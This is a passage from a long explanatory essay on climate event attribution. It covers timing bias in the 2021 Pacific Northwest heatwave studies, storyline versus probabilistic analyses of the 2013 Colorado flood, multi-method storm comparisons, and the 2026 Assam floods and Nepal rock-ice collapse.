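Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, argue that analyzing an extreme event soon after it happens biases estimates of how common such events are. A commuter would have the same problem if she calculated, on the evening of the worst train delay in years, how often trains run very late. She would probably overestimate how common such delays are if she included that day, because the delay prompted her to calculate, and she would probably underestimate it if she left that day out, because she would be removing the worst day from her data.

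World Weather Attribution used to leave the event out of the fit, but decided that researchers could include it if the event definition did not depend on the event. The team gave the same reason for including 2021. The rule protects against drawing the study area around the hottest places, but it does not remove the timing bias, because the heatwave would still have determined when researchers did the analysis even if they had chosen the area decades earlier.

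Miralles and Davison correct for this by including the reason for stopping in the fit. Researchers normally choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which means maximising the product of the probability densities f(x) for all the years. The corrected version supposes that they would begin a study as soon as a year exceeded some threshold η. For a series that ends in year T, they maximise

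[f(x₁)/F(η)] × … × [f(x_T₋₁)/F(η)] × [f(x_T)/(1 − F(η))]

where F(η) is the probability that a year stays below the threshold. Dividing by F(η) allows for the fact that all the earlier years had to be below the threshold, since otherwise the study would have taken place sooner. Dividing by 1 − F(η) allows for the fact that the last year had to be above it.

The weak point is the threshold, because researchers rarely state in advance what would make them begin a study. For Portland, Miralles and Davison assumed that it was a hottest day at least 4°C above the average for 1981–2010. They then compared the climates of 1951 and 2021, with these results:

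| Fit to the Portland data | Probability ratio for exceeding 41.7°C | Return period of the 2021 heat, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2021 included | 3.31 (3.20–3.44) | 736 (147–5,744) |
| Standard, 2021 left out | 1.41 (0.94–2.10) | Infinite |
| Corrected, 2021 included | 3.77 (3.68–3.86) | 1,830 (183–16,987) |
| Corrected, 2021 left out | 1.51 (1.06–2.14) | Infinite |

The ratios are far below 150 partly because they concern Portland's previous record of 41.7°C, not the 46.7°C of 2021, and because they leave out any warming before 1951. With 2021 included, the correction more than doubles the return period but slightly increases the ratio, so there is no sign here that the study's timing exaggerated the influence of climate change.

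Leaving out 2021 has a much larger effect, cutting the ratio by more than half. In the standard fit, the range then includes 1, so the earlier Portland data alone do not show that such heat had become more likely. The evidence for the whole region is stronger, because its hottest days had clearly warmed before 2021.

Miralles and Davison also tested the methods on artificial data with known return periods. The estimate for a 1,000-year event could easily fall between 250 and 4,000 years. They advise researchers to avoid giving a return period for the event that prompted the study, or at least to state the uncertainty. They also say researchers who do not use the correction should generally leave the event out. But when leaving it out yields an estimate that the event was impossible, as in Portland, they prefer to include it and apply the correction.

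Choosing a place to study because it had an extreme event also makes the event seem rarer than it is. If researchers watch S independent places, an event with a return period of m years at each place will occur somewhere about every m/S years. Philip and colleagues made a similar calculation for the whole world. The heat affected about 1.5% of the Earth's land, so there are roughly 60 areas of that size. If each has such a heatwave once in 1,000 years, one will occur somewhere about every 15 years.

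### Other estimates of the same heatwave

Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, had little confidence in conclusions drawn from curves fitted to past temperatures. The heat was far above the upper limits of their curves too. When they added 2021 to the data, the curves fitted significantly worse at many stations, which suggests that the heatwave did not belong to the same distribution as earlier ones. They therefore used a storyline approach, with two regional climate models, and found that human influence had added about 1°C, half of World Weather Attribution's central estimate. This figure does not show how much more likely the heatwave had become. Michael Wehner was an author of both papers, so the disagreement was about methods rather than between rival groups.

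*Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023), which Wehner also worked on, examines whether better statistics could have shown in advance that such heat was possible. The researchers used only data from before the heatwave, recorded at 438 stations between 1950 and 2020. When they fitted a separate curve to each station and allowed only for greenhouse gases, the 2021 heat exceeded the estimated upper limit at 38% of stations. Adding drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced this to 28%. The share fell to about 10% when they also required the curves to vary smoothly across the region, so that each station's estimate used data from its neighbours. It fell to 3.4% when they also allowed for a heatwave affecting many stations at once.

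Much of the apparent impossibility therefore came from treating each station's short record in isolation. Zhang and colleagues offer a way around the choice between including and excluding the event, because they leave it out and still find that it was possible almost everywhere. Their results do not imply that the heatwave was common, however. Zhang and colleagues also describe a study in which McKinnon and Simpson searched a large set of climate simulations for comparable extremes and found a return period of about 100,000 years.

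Fleishman, Rupp and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Publications on the Anomalous June 2021 Heat Wave*, reviewed more than 70 articles. The University of Washington summary, by one of the co-authors, shows how widely the estimates vary:

| | Studies of past measurements | Studies of climate simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Return period | 200 to 1,000 years | 56 to 100,000 years |
| Probability ratio | At least 340, or infinite | At least 8 |

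Estimates of how much hotter climate change made the heatwave vary less, from 0.8 to 3.1°C, depending on the method and the exact area. World Weather Attribution's estimate of 2.0°C is near the middle.

### How much the weather contributed

A strong ridge of high pressure caused the heatwave. Sinking air beneath it warmed through compression, the sky was clear at the time of year when the sun is highest, and winds from the land kept the cool sea air away. Zhang and colleagues also mention a more unusual factor, an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air) that had crossed the Pacific several days earlier. Its moisture released heat as it condensed, so the air was already warm before it sank. *How Did an Atmospheric River Intensify the June 2021 Pacific Northwest Heat* (2026), from the research centre CW3E, reports that scientists are still studying this effect.

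Some researchers emphasize this combination of weather. Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2024), in *The Pacific Northwest Heat Wave of 25–30 June 2021*, explain the event by several factors that occurred together, including a record-breaking ridge. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) notes that earlier heatwaves had similar ingredients, but several of those ingredients were exceptionally strong in 2021.

Most of the heatwave's magnitude, in degrees, came from the weather. Climate change accounts for 5 to 20% of it in the studies that Fleishman and colleagues reviewed. As with the Russian heatwave, climate change can contribute a small share of the magnitude and still greatly change the event's probability. The share also depends on the baseline. Temperatures were 16 to 20°C above average for late June, so a 2°C contribution from climate change is only about a tenth of the excess. But they were only about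 5°C above the hottest day of an average year, and 2°C is about 40% of that.

The ridge is also partly linked to climate change. Meteorologists measure its strength by the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Warm air expands, so global warming raises this height everywhere. Philip and colleagues argue that the record height was not especially unusual after accounting for this trend. They also compared the weather pattern of 28 June with those of days in earlier Junes and Julys, and found that about 1% were closely similar. Roughly a third of days in those months have as few close matches or fewer. They concluded that the circulation was highly unusual, but not enough to explain the record temperatures by itself.

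This does not explain why the heat exceeded earlier records by so much. One possibility is that a rare combination of weather occurred by chance, on top of about 2°C of warming. The other is that some effect amplified the heat beyond what the steady trend implies. Dry soil could do this because it cools the air less through evaporation, and some places, including parts of western Oregon, had received only 20 to 40% of their usual rain since March. But the north of the region had been wet, and climate models showed no such amplification, according to the rapid study.

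World Weather Attribution assumed in its calculations that the heatwave was bad luck, and called for more research on whether warming had strengthened an amplifying effect. Four years later, Fleishman and colleagues still found it unclear whether extreme temperatures in the region were rising faster than average ones. If warming did strengthen an amplifying effect, climate change may have added more than 2°C, and the next such heatwave could come much sooner than a 1,000-year return period suggests.

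## The Colorado flood of 2013

Between 9 and 16 September 2013, about 17 inches (430 mm) of rain fell around Boulder, Colorado, where September usually brings less than 2 inches. On 12 September, the city received almost twice its previous daily record. The floods killed at least nine people and caused more than 2 billion dollars of damage. Low pressure over the western United States and higher pressure over the southern plains drew moist air north from the tropical Pacific and the Gulf of Mexico. The air rose over the steep eastern slopes of the Rocky Mountains, cooled and dropped its water. A similar storm had hit the area in September 1938.

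Researchers disagreed about the size of warming's effect on the heatwaves in Russia and the Pacific Northwest, and even about the direction of its effect on the rain in Colorado.

### A wetter atmosphere with fewer heavy rains

Martin Hoerling of NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, had worked on Dole's study of the Russian heatwave. In 2014, he and his colleagues published the first attribution study of the flood. They used a global climate model to simulate 1871 to 2013 12 times, with the observed sea temperatures, sea ice and greenhouse gases. They compared five-day September rainfall over north-eastern Colorado in roughly the first and last 30 years of that period. In the model, the air over the region held about 6% more moisture in the recent years, but rainfall totals that had been among the wettest 1% became 44% less frequent. Hoerling's team concluded that climate change had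 not made such rain more likely or more intense, and had probably made it rarer. Climate Central (2014) reported that he called the results surprising.

Klaus Wolter, a member of the team, explains in NOAA's article *Rising atmospheric moisture from global warming not to blame* (2014) that moisture is necessary for such rain but not sufficient. Winds from the east must also push the air up the slopes, and the air higher up must be cool enough for the moist air to keep rising. The storms of 1938 and 2013 both involved the remnants of tropical weather systems. If such systems reach Colorado less often in a warmer climate, heavy September rain could become rarer even though the air is moister.

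The study relied on one model and did not establish why heavy rain declined. None of the 12 simulations of September 2013 reproduced the observed rain. The threshold for the model's wettest 1% of periods was about 49 mm, averaged over the region, whereas the flood brought about 84 mm, so a decline in moderately heavy rain does not guarantee a decline in rain as extreme as this.

A 44% decline corresponds to a probability ratio of 0.56 and a FAR of about −0.8, which cannot be a share of the risk because it is negative. The FAR also no longer equals the probability of necessity, because that requires monotonicity, the assumption that emissions never prevent heavy rains, and if heavy rains became rarer, emissions must have prevented some. A heavy rain that still occurs might have happened anyway, or it might have needed the emissions. So even if Hoerling's figures are right, we cannot tell from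 them whether this flood would have happened without climate change.

### Taking the weather pattern as given

Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, argued that researchers studying events like this one should instead take the weather pattern as given and ask how known changes in heat and moisture affected its consequences. For a flood, this means asking where the water came from and whether warmer seas added to it. They concluded that high sea temperatures, partly due to human influence, had contributed to the Colorado flood.

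They separate the weather pattern from heat and moisture because scientists understand heat and moisture much better. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. This follows from basic physics, and measurements over the oceans agree with it. Changes in atmospheric circulation, the large-scale movement of air, are much harder to predict. Temperature differences drive the winds, and warming alters these differences in ways that can work against each other. For example, the Arctic warms faster than the tropics, which reduces the contrast between them. The resulting changes in circulation are usually small compared with natural variability. A large change in one simulation may disappear in the next or in another model.

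Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, called this the storyline approach and compared it to accident investigation. A plane crash investigator works out how each factor contributed to that crash, and does not usually begin by estimating how often planes crash. Shepherd's example is another study led by Hoerling, of the 2011 Texas drought and heatwave. It found that unusual Pacific sea temperatures were the main cause of the drought, but that human influence had added about 0.7°C to the heat, or 20% of the amount by which temperatures exceeded the average.

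### Rerunning the rainy week

In *Diagnosing conditional anthropogenic contributions to heavy Colorado rainfall in September 2013*, Pall, Patricola and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to the flood. They doubted that any practical number of ordinary climate simulations would produce such an unusual weather pattern, so they imposed it using observations. They started a regional weather model from the conditions observed on 7 September, two days before the rain, and gave it the observed conditions at its edges every six hours. They ran the model 101 times with small random differences.

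For the counterfactual, they estimated the effect of human influence by running a global model 50 times with it and 50 times without it. They subtracted the difference from the observed temperatures, humidity, winds and sea temperatures, and lowered greenhouse gases to pre-industrial levels. Then they ran the regional model another 101 times. Because they adjusted the winds, the weather pattern was not perfectly fixed, but its main features hardly changed.

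The week's rainfall was 30% greater with human influence, give or take 9 percentage points. North-eastern Colorado was 1.3°C warmer, which would allow the air to hold about 9% more water. Water vapour rose by 15%, because winds also carried more moisture into the region. Pall and colleagues suggest that a feedback made rainfall increase more than water vapour did. As the extra vapour condensed, it released heat, which made the air rise faster and drew in more moist air. Rain from rapidly rising air increased by 45%, and other rain by 17%.

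Less than a third of the increase therefore follows directly from the well-understood relation between temperature and moisture. The rest depends on how well the models represent storms and winds, a dependence the storyline approach was supposed to avoid. The 9-point margin includes only the variation between runs, not possible errors in the models. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) notes that storyline studies rarely address how uncertain an event's severity remains when the weather pattern is given.

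Pall and colleagues also counted how often the simulated rain, averaged over their study area, reached the observed total of 82 mm. It did so in 54% of runs with human influence and 27% of runs without it, a ratio of 2.0. The ratio varied with the threshold, but its lower bound stayed above 1.3 for thresholds between 65 and 100 mm, so they concluded that human influence had made such heavy rain at least 1.3 times as likely.

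These are probabilities for a week in which the weather pattern has already occurred. Under Hannart and colleagues' assumptions, they give a probability of sufficiency of about 0.37, compared with about 0.001 for the Pacific Northwest heatwave in any given year. Human influence looks much closer to a sufficient cause here because the researchers assumed that the rare weather had occurred.

### Leaving out the likelihood of the pattern

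Shepherd shows how the two approaches fit together. Let E be the extreme rain and D the weather pattern. The probability of the rain is

P(E) = P(E|D) × P(D) + P(E|not D) × P(not D)

where P(E|D) is the probability of the rain given the pattern. If such rain almost never occurs without the pattern, the last term is negligible, and the overall probability ratio is the product of two ratios:

PR = [P₁(E|D) / P₀(E|D)] × [P₁(D) / P₀(D)]

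The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the climates with and without human influence. Pall and colleagues estimated the first ratio at about 2, but could not estimate the second, which measures whether the pattern has become more common. If it has become half as common, the two changes cancel and such floods are no more likely than before. *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) relates the two approaches in a similar way.

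Hoerling's result and Pall's can therefore both be true. An overall ratio of 0.56 and a first ratio of 2 would require a second ratio of 0.28, so the pattern would have to be 72% rarer. The calculation is only illustrative, because the two teams studied different amounts of rain. But 72% is a very large drop, so errors in one or both models probably explain part of the difference between the results.

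Shepherd argues that researchers should assume the pattern's frequency has not changed unless they have strong grounds to think otherwise. He considers it an advantage to keep this uncertain part separate from the part they can estimate. The separation helps someone who wants to know how climate change affected the flood of 2013. But a city engineer deciding how large to build Boulder's drains needs the overall ratio, which can't be calculated without an estimate of the change in the pattern's frequency.

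### Which mistake is worse

Supporters of each approach say the other is prone to a particular kind of error. Trenberth and colleagues object that the probabilistic approach starts from the assumption that climate change had no effect, and requires researchers to disprove this again for every kind of event. Shepherd warns that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". When natural variability is large and models are unreliable, researchers will often get a false negative, failing to detect an effect that exists.

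Peter Stott, who led the study of the 2003 heatwave, and others have replied that looking only at heat and moisture could produce false positives. Warming almost always adds moisture, so researchers might always find a human role, even when changes in circulation cancel it. Friederike Otto and co-authors cite the heavy rain in Germany in 2013. The extra moisture alone should have turned a 1-in-200-year event into a 1-in-120-year event, but their simulations showed no change in the event's likelihood. Stott's group also warned that mistaken attribution could lead governments to spend money on the wrong precautions.

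A false positive can also arise in a subtler way. The atmosphere is chaotic, so if researchers recreate an extreme storm very precisely, almost any change to the starting conditions is likely to weaken it. They might then credit climate change with a difference that any disturbance would have produced. Shepherd suggests also changing the conditions in the opposite direction. In one such test, Hurricane Sandy of 2012 became slightly weaker in the climate of 1900 and much stronger in that of 2100, which random disturbance would not explain. The problem is probably small in the Colorado study, because the observed rain was close to the middle of the simulated range.

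Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd (2019), in *Severe Weather Event Attribution*, use the Colorado flood to argue that the dispute is partly about values. They quote Myles Allen's statement that missing a real effect does "no particular harm to climate scientists as a group", whereas a false claim damages their reputation. Lloyd and Oreskes had objected earlier that the people most at risk are those whom extreme weather may harm. Missing a real effect could leave them unprepared.

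An older debate in philosophy underlies this one. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot accept or reject a hypothesis without judging how bad each possible mistake would be, because evidence is never conclusive. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that they can instead report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Defenders of the probabilistic approach seem to follow Jeffrey's advice.

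Winsberg and colleagues answer that reporting probabilities also involves values. Suppose a forecaster is confident only that the chance of rain lies between 50% and 75%. Reporting 65% would tell her client more than reporting the full range, but she would be less confident that it is right. To choose, she has to decide how much confidence to give up for information, and no evidence about the weather can settle that. Winsberg and colleagues think that Allen and Stott prefer confidence and that Shepherd prefers information. They recommend using both approaches and making the values behind them clear.

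This argument refutes the claim that the probabilistic approach is free of values, but it does not show that the two approaches are equally accurate. Their relative accuracy depends on how often changes in circulation offset or reinforce changes in moisture. Hoerling's finding that such rain had not become more likely is compatible with an increase in severity for a given weather pattern, so it is not a false negative about the flood's severity. Readers of NOAA's headline might misread the finding as showing that climate change had no effect on the flood.

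Philosophers have since questioned whether the storyline approach is especially prone to overstatement. Changes in circulation can also make an event worse, in which case a storyline study gives too low an estimate. They add that the probabilistic approach has related problems. A team that uses only a few climate models may happen to choose ones that exaggerate the effect, and a model that performs well in today's climate may still predict changes incorrectly.

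They also argue that defining a heatwave by its temperature alone ignores circulation, much as a storyline study does. Stott's study of the 2003 heatwave used the average summer temperature, although a persistent high-pressure system had helped to cause the heat. This criticism is less convincing. If warming makes such systems rarer in a simulation, there will be fewer hot summers to count, so the change will affect the probability ratio, whereas it would not affect the result of a storyline study.

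### Searching the past for similar weather

ClimaMeter also takes the weather pattern as given, by comparing an event with similar past weather. *A methodology for attributing extratropical cyclones to climate change* applies this kind of method to Storm Alex, which struck southern France and northern Italy in October 2020. The researchers divided a reconstruction of past weather into an earlier period, 1950–1985, and a later one, 1985–2021. They then compared 30 storms similar to Alex from each period to see whether the later ones brought more rain.

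The method is quick and does not require a climate model. Researchers can also check whether similar patterns have become more common, which gives some evidence about the ratio that Pall and colleagues could not estimate. But observations alone cannot show that emissions caused a change between the periods. Slow natural variations in the oceans can also affect the comparison. For instance, storms like Babet, which hit Britain and Ireland in October 2023, are about 7.5 times more likely when the North Atlantic is in the warm phase of such a variation.

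Exceptional weather also has few close matches. Thompson, Ermis and Athanase (2026) point out in *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution* that the method assumes the circulation characterises the event. This works well for heat but less well for some floods, such as Colorado's in 2013, where local storms and the source of the moisture matter too. In *Multi-method attribution analysis of extreme precipitation in Boulder, Colorado*, Eden, Wolter and colleagues traced where the moisture came from to show how difficult it is to separate the effects of circulation from those of heat and moisture. Warmer seas put more vapour into the air, but the amount the air picks up also depends on which seas the winds carry it across.

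### Several methods for one storm

Thompson and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum, according to how closely researchers hold the weather to what actually happened. In forecast-based attribution, researchers rerun a weather forecast with cooler oceans and lower greenhouse gas levels, and the method's place on the spectrum depends on when the forecast starts. If it starts well before the event, the weather can still develop differently, so researchers can estimate a change in likelihood. Shortly before the event, the outcome is almost certain, and they can estimate only how its severity changed. Researchers using this method estimated that climate change made the Pacific Northwest heatwave 8 times more likely and 1.3°C hotter, compared with World Weather Attribution's estimates of at least 150 times and 2°C.

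Thompson and colleagues also compared four early studies of Storm Boris, which flooded central Europe in September 2024:

| Method | Climates compared | Change in rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic (World Weather Attribution) | Present and 1.3°C cooler | 7% more |
| Similar past weather (ClimaMeter) | 1979–2001 and 2001–2023 | Up to 20% more |
| Global model with the observed winds imposed | Present and 1.3°C cooler | 9% more |
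| Regional model with altered surroundings (KNMI) | Present and 1.5°C cooler | 7.5% more |

All four estimates show an increase in rain, and three are close to the 9% or so expected from the extra moisture. ClimaMeter's is the highest, even though it compares two periods with less warming between them, so natural variability may have contributed to it. World Weather Attribution found that such rain had become twice as likely, but that similar weather patterns had not become more common. These results suggest that the same kind of weather now brings more rain.

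These teams had defined the storm differently, however, so their figures are hard to compare. Shirin Ermis of the University of Oxford and co-authors therefore analysed Storm Babet themselves, using similar past weather, a regional model with altered surroundings and forecast-based attribution, alongside a probabilistic method. In *A comparison of storyline attribution methods for a midlatitude cyclone* (2025), they argue that storyline methods are better for estimating changes in severity, but that changes in frequency require a probabilistic method. World Weather Attribution had already made a probabilistic estimate for part of the storm in *Climate change made the extreme rainfall associated with flooding in Midleton, Ireland*, finding that two-day October rain as heavy as Babet's in County Cork had become more than twice as likely and about 13% more intense.

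A year later, *Multi-method extreme event attribution* (Ermis, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the methods also differed in how well they reproduced the observed weather, and that this affected the results. For events with an uncertain response to climate change, one method might even indicate that climate change had made a storm worse and another that it had made the storm milder. Methods can therefore disagree because one of them has simulated or selected weather that does not sufficiently resemble the event, whereas for the Russian heatwave they disagreed largely because researchers had used them to answer different questions.

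Researchers can expose this problem by using several methods, provided they check how well each one reproduced the weather before comparing the results. Copernicus plans to use both probabilistic methods and comparisons with similar past weather in its new European attribution service (Happé, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational Extreme Event Monitoring and Attribution Service*).

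## The Assam and Himalayan floods of 2026

Repeated floods in Upper Assam, in north-eastern India, killed at least 99 people between late June and early August 2026. The worst rain fell between 18 and 21 July and flooded 794 villages. World Weather Attribution's *Flood impacts in Assam driven by high exposure and structural vulnerability* (2026) estimates that more than 500,000 people were affected across the region. The state government had already reported 1.1 million affected in 25 districts by 28 July, according to the Red Cross federation (IFRC, 2026). On 26 August, part of a mountain in Nepal collapsed and set off a flood that killed more than 1,300 people. World Weather Attribution investigated both disasters. It found no influence of climate change on the rain in Assam, and it did not attempt the usual calculation for Nepal.

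### Ordinary rain in Assam

The team measured rainfall over the wettest three days of the monsoon season, to capture the burst that began the flooding, and over the wettest 30 days, because soaked ground makes later floods worse. Both totals had return periods of less than two years, so rain this heavy falls in more than half of all years. EastMojo's *Monsoon paradox* (2026) reports a rainfall deficit of 29% for the season as a whole, yet the water reached districts outside the state's traditional flood belt. A resident whose family had to be rescued told Newsday that the calamity was of a size "we had never seen before".

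A flood can be much rarer than the rain that causes it. The Brahmaputra carries sediment down from the Himalayas, which raises its bed and leaves less room for water. Embankments can make flooding worse because they trap silt, block natural drainage and sometimes breach. World Weather Attribution also blames deforestation and the loss of wetlands, and notes that colonial plantations pushed many communities onto riverbanks that flood. The team's measures may also have missed the most damaging rain, because the region has few weather stations and a three-day total for a large area can hide a cloudburst over one valley.

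A review of 35 studies suggests that human changes to the land now explain more of the variation in Assam's flood frequency than natural differences in rainfall do. This finding is about Assam's floods in general, and does not show how high the water would have risen in July 2026 if the wetlands had still been there.

### No effect and no detectable effect

The best estimates from the rainfall data showed no trend, but they were so uncertain that the team could not rule out an increase or a decrease. In the climate models, too, 1.4°C of warming had not "materially altered" the likelihood or intensity of the rain, but the models reproduced the region's rainfall poorly. *Rapid urbanisation and climate change key drivers of dramatic flood impacts*, the group's study of the 2024 floods around Kathmandu, reported a similar problem, as rainfall datasets differed on how exceptional the rain had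 been.

How much researchers can learn from a probability ratio of 1 depends on its uncertainty range. A range of 0.95 to 1.05 is good evidence that the cause made almost no difference. If the range is 0.4 to 2.5, the cause may have doubled the probability, halved it or not changed it, so researchers have learned little. The Assam result is closer to the second case.

Suppose that a region's heaviest three-day rain has become 10% heavier over 70 years, which is about what the extra moisture from 1.4°C of warming would produce, and that its standard deviation from year to year is 30% of the average. A straight line fitted to 70 perfect annual measurements would estimate the increase with a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. Researchers would find a statistically significant increase only about one time in eight. The other seven times, they would correctly report no detectable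 trend, even though the rain had become heavier.

People drew firmer conclusions both for and against a role for climate change. In July, before the study appeared, Climate Fact Checks' *The Flood That Was Forecast* stated that climate change had altered the speed, geography and frequency of Assam's floods. Afterwards, Mongabay's *Infrastructure and land use behind devastating India monsoon floods* reported that the research pointed to structural failures "rather than climate change". The study supports neither statement. The rain was so common that something else must explain much of the damage, but this does not show whether warming had changed the rain. World Weather Attribution's own headline was more exact, referring to "uncertain rainfall trends".

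### The collapse in Nepal

On the morning of 26 August, about two square kilometres of rock and glacier ice broke off Langtang Lirung, a mountain near Nepal's border with China. The impact shook the ground so hard that the US Geological Survey first reported an earthquake. Friction probably melted some of the falling ice, and the avalanche hit more ice buried in the valley floor. The resulting flood of water, rock and mud reached a border post 22 km away within seven minutes, according to World Weather Attribution's *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits* (2026). By 17 September, the two countries had counted 1,446 dead and at least 6,669 missing, the news agency AFP reported in *'No doubt' of climate change role in deadly China-Nepal flood* (2026).

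Early reports blamed a collapsing glacier. Satellite images then showed that the bedrock under the glacier had given way and taken the ice with it. As of 8 September, nobody had produced a formal rapid attribution study, according to *What can – and cannot – be said about global warming’s role in the 2026 Himalayan floods* (Keating, McSweeney and colleagues, 2026).

One reason was the number of causes. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake had shaken the mountain in 2015 and may have weakened the rock. Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, holds fractured rock together, and it had been thawing at this altitude for years. The glacier retreated about 450 metres between 1990 and 2020, which may have removed support from the slope. Meltwater can also run into cracks and widen them. These causes affect one another, and an ordinary climate model does not simulate the cracks in a particular rock face.

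The other reason was the lack of a record. *Climate change a 'likely contributing factor' in deadly Nepal floods* (Heath, 2026) quotes World Weather Attribution's estimate that rock avalanches of this size happen about once every 1,000 to 10,000 years. At a rate of one per 1,000 years, a century of observations has about a 10% chance of including one. If warming doubled the rate, the chance would be about 18%. The record would probably be empty either way, so researchers could not use it to detect the doubling. Heatwave researchers can fit a curve to the hottest day of every year, including ordinary years, but a slope that has not collapsed provides no comparable measurement of how close it came to collapsing.

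### What researchers have published since

World Weather Attribution released a report on 17 September that gathered what scientists knew about the possible causes and how each had changed. The group said it had not conducted "a conventional attribution study", and it gave no probability ratio. It described climate change as a destabilising factor on a slope already prone to fail, not as the fundamental cause.

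Some of the individual changes can be measured well. The altitude above which the ground stays frozen had risen by roughly 100 metres per decade, and glaciers in the region had thinned by about half a metre a year since 2000. August was about 5°C warmer than normal, and climate change accounted for 1.5°C of this, according to *Climate change likely to have helped trigger Nepal glacier collapse, scientists say* (Reuters, 2026). Heavy snow the previous autumn had also added to the meltwater.

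The 1.5°C is an attribution only of the temperature. To attribute the collapse, researchers would need to know whether the slope would have held in an August only 3.5°C warmer than normal, after decades with less thawing, and nobody knows this. Jakob Steiner, a geoscientist at the University of Graz, told Keating and colleagues that attributing separate factors, such as the glacier's retreat, might be possible, but that attributing the event as a whole would be harder.

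Robert Rohde, chief scientist of the research group Berkeley Earth, pointed out that the slope failed during the warmest August days on record there. He thought it would be "a hell of a coincidence" if global warming were not partly to blame. The timing is some evidence that heat or meltwater set off the collapse. It is weaker evidence that emissions contributed, because most of that month's unusual warmth was natural. It is also less surprising than it looks that the collapse came in a warm year, since every recent summer has been among the warmest on record.

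In October, researchers used seismic data from Nepal and China to identify dozens of small seismic events in the weeks before the collapse (de Chassey, 2026, *New Study Reveals Clues About the Origins of Nepal’s Deadly Flood*). The finding suggests that the slope was already failing gradually, and it might help people design warning systems. But a slope weakened by an earthquake could also fail gradually, so the seismic events don't show how much warming contributed.

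News headlines went further than the evidence. PBS News' *Climate change made deadly Nepal glacier and rock collapse more likely* (2026) also reports that the analysis did not determine whether the collapse would have happened without climate change. Nepali Times' *Climate warming set off Nepal disaster* (2026) names warming as the trigger in its title, but World Weather Attribution had not claimed to identify a trigger. Friederike Otto told reporters there was "absolutely no doubt" that climate change had helped prepare the slope for failure. This is compatible with her group's report, because a factor can weaken a slope that would have collapsed anyway.

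### Raising the risk and causing the event

Most scientists who commented on the Nepal collapse accepted that climate change makes such events more likely (general causation), but declined to say that this one would not have happened without it (single-event causation). Steiner said the collapse "could have happened without" climate change, but that warming had made it more likely. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote in *What we can and cannot say about climate change* (2026) that a definitive attribution of this collapse "may never be possible".

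In an interview with Johanna Son, Benjamin Horton of the City University of Hong Kong compared the problem to smoking, which he said does not cause every case of lung cancer but is known to increase the risk. The comparison is useful, but doctors know much more about the risk from smoking. If smokers develop lung cancer 20 times as often as similar non-smokers, the probability that a given smoker's cancer would not have occurred without smoking is at least 1 − 1/20, or 95%. For collapsing mountains, scientists are confident only that the ratio is above 1, and a ratio of 1.1 would give a probability of only 9%, under the assumptions described earlier. Knowing only that warming raises the risk is therefore not enough to tell whether this collapse probably required it.

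The general claim also rests more on physics than on counting collapses. Hausfather cites a 2021 survey that found an apparent increase in large glacier-related landslides in High Mountain Asia between 1998 and 2018, but cautioned that the sample was small and that the link with warming needed more research. *Himalayan permafrost is permanent no longer* (Haeberli and Byers, 2026) lists four disasters since 2021 that began in permafrost, three in the Himalayas and one in Switzerland. Such a list cannot show that the rate has risen, particularly as satellites now reveal collapses that people would once have missed. In *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?*, Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of event attribution, insists that attributing one event be kept separate from detecting a change in weather statistics. In the Himalayas, researchers have good physical reasons to expect more collapses,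 but the statistical evidence for an increase is still weak.

Defining the event is a problem here as well. Unlike a heatwave, a collapse that does not happen this year may only be delayed, because the slope is still weak. Suppose warming brought the collapse forward by 80 years. Warming was then a necessary cause of a collapse in 2026, but not of a collapse by 2110. Both answers are correct, but the first matters more for the people who lived in the valley in 2026.

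### How sceptics used the bedrock

When it emerged that bedrock had failed first, some climate sceptics took this as proof that climate change had played no part. Keating and colleagues name Matthew Wielicki, whom the Trump administration had recently appointed to lead the US Global Change Research Program, and the commentator Matt Ridley. The sceptics were right to criticise the early reports, which had wrongly attributed the disaster to a collapsing glacier and so made the link with warming seem obvious.

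But the failure of the rock does not exclude warming as a cause, because thawing permafrost and meltwater weaken rock as well as ice. Bethan Davies, a glaciologist at Newcastle University, told Keating and colleagues that the tragedy would have been much smaller if only rock had fallen, because ice supplied the water for the flood.

Sceptics also argue that mountains collapsed long before modern warming. Hausfather agrees, and cites a 1962 avalanche of rock and ice in Peru that had no apparent trigger and killed around 4,000 people. Such collapses can happen without warming, but warming may still have made them more likely, just as heatwaves happened in 1900 but are more common now.

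### What null results do for credibility

If a research group always reported that climate change had made an event worse, we could not learn from its reports whether this was true. If a method instead finds an influence in 90% of the cases where there is one and in 30% of the cases where there is none, a positive result triples the odds that the influence is real. Readers can only judge how much weight to give a positive result if the group also publishes its null results. World Weather Attribution published a null result for the Assam floods, in which at least 99 people had died and which others had already blamed on climate change.

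However, the Assam study is better evidence of the group's honesty than of its accuracy. With so few weather stations and such weak models, the group would probably have found no clear trend even if there was one. A null result tests the method properly only where the data could reveal a plausibly sized effect.

The group also applied different standards to the two floods. For Assam, it looked for a change in the rain itself, rather than inferring that warming had contributed from the fact that warmer air holds more moisture. For Nepal, it inferred from the physics that warming had contributed, without any evidence that such collapses had become more frequent. If it had treated Nepal like Assam, it would have reported no detectable effect. There are reasons for the difference, since changes in the monsoon winds can cancel the effect of extra moisture, while measurements near the collapse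 showed that the ice was shrinking and the ground was thawing. But these are changes in the conditions for a collapse, and the group could not test how strongly they affect its probability.

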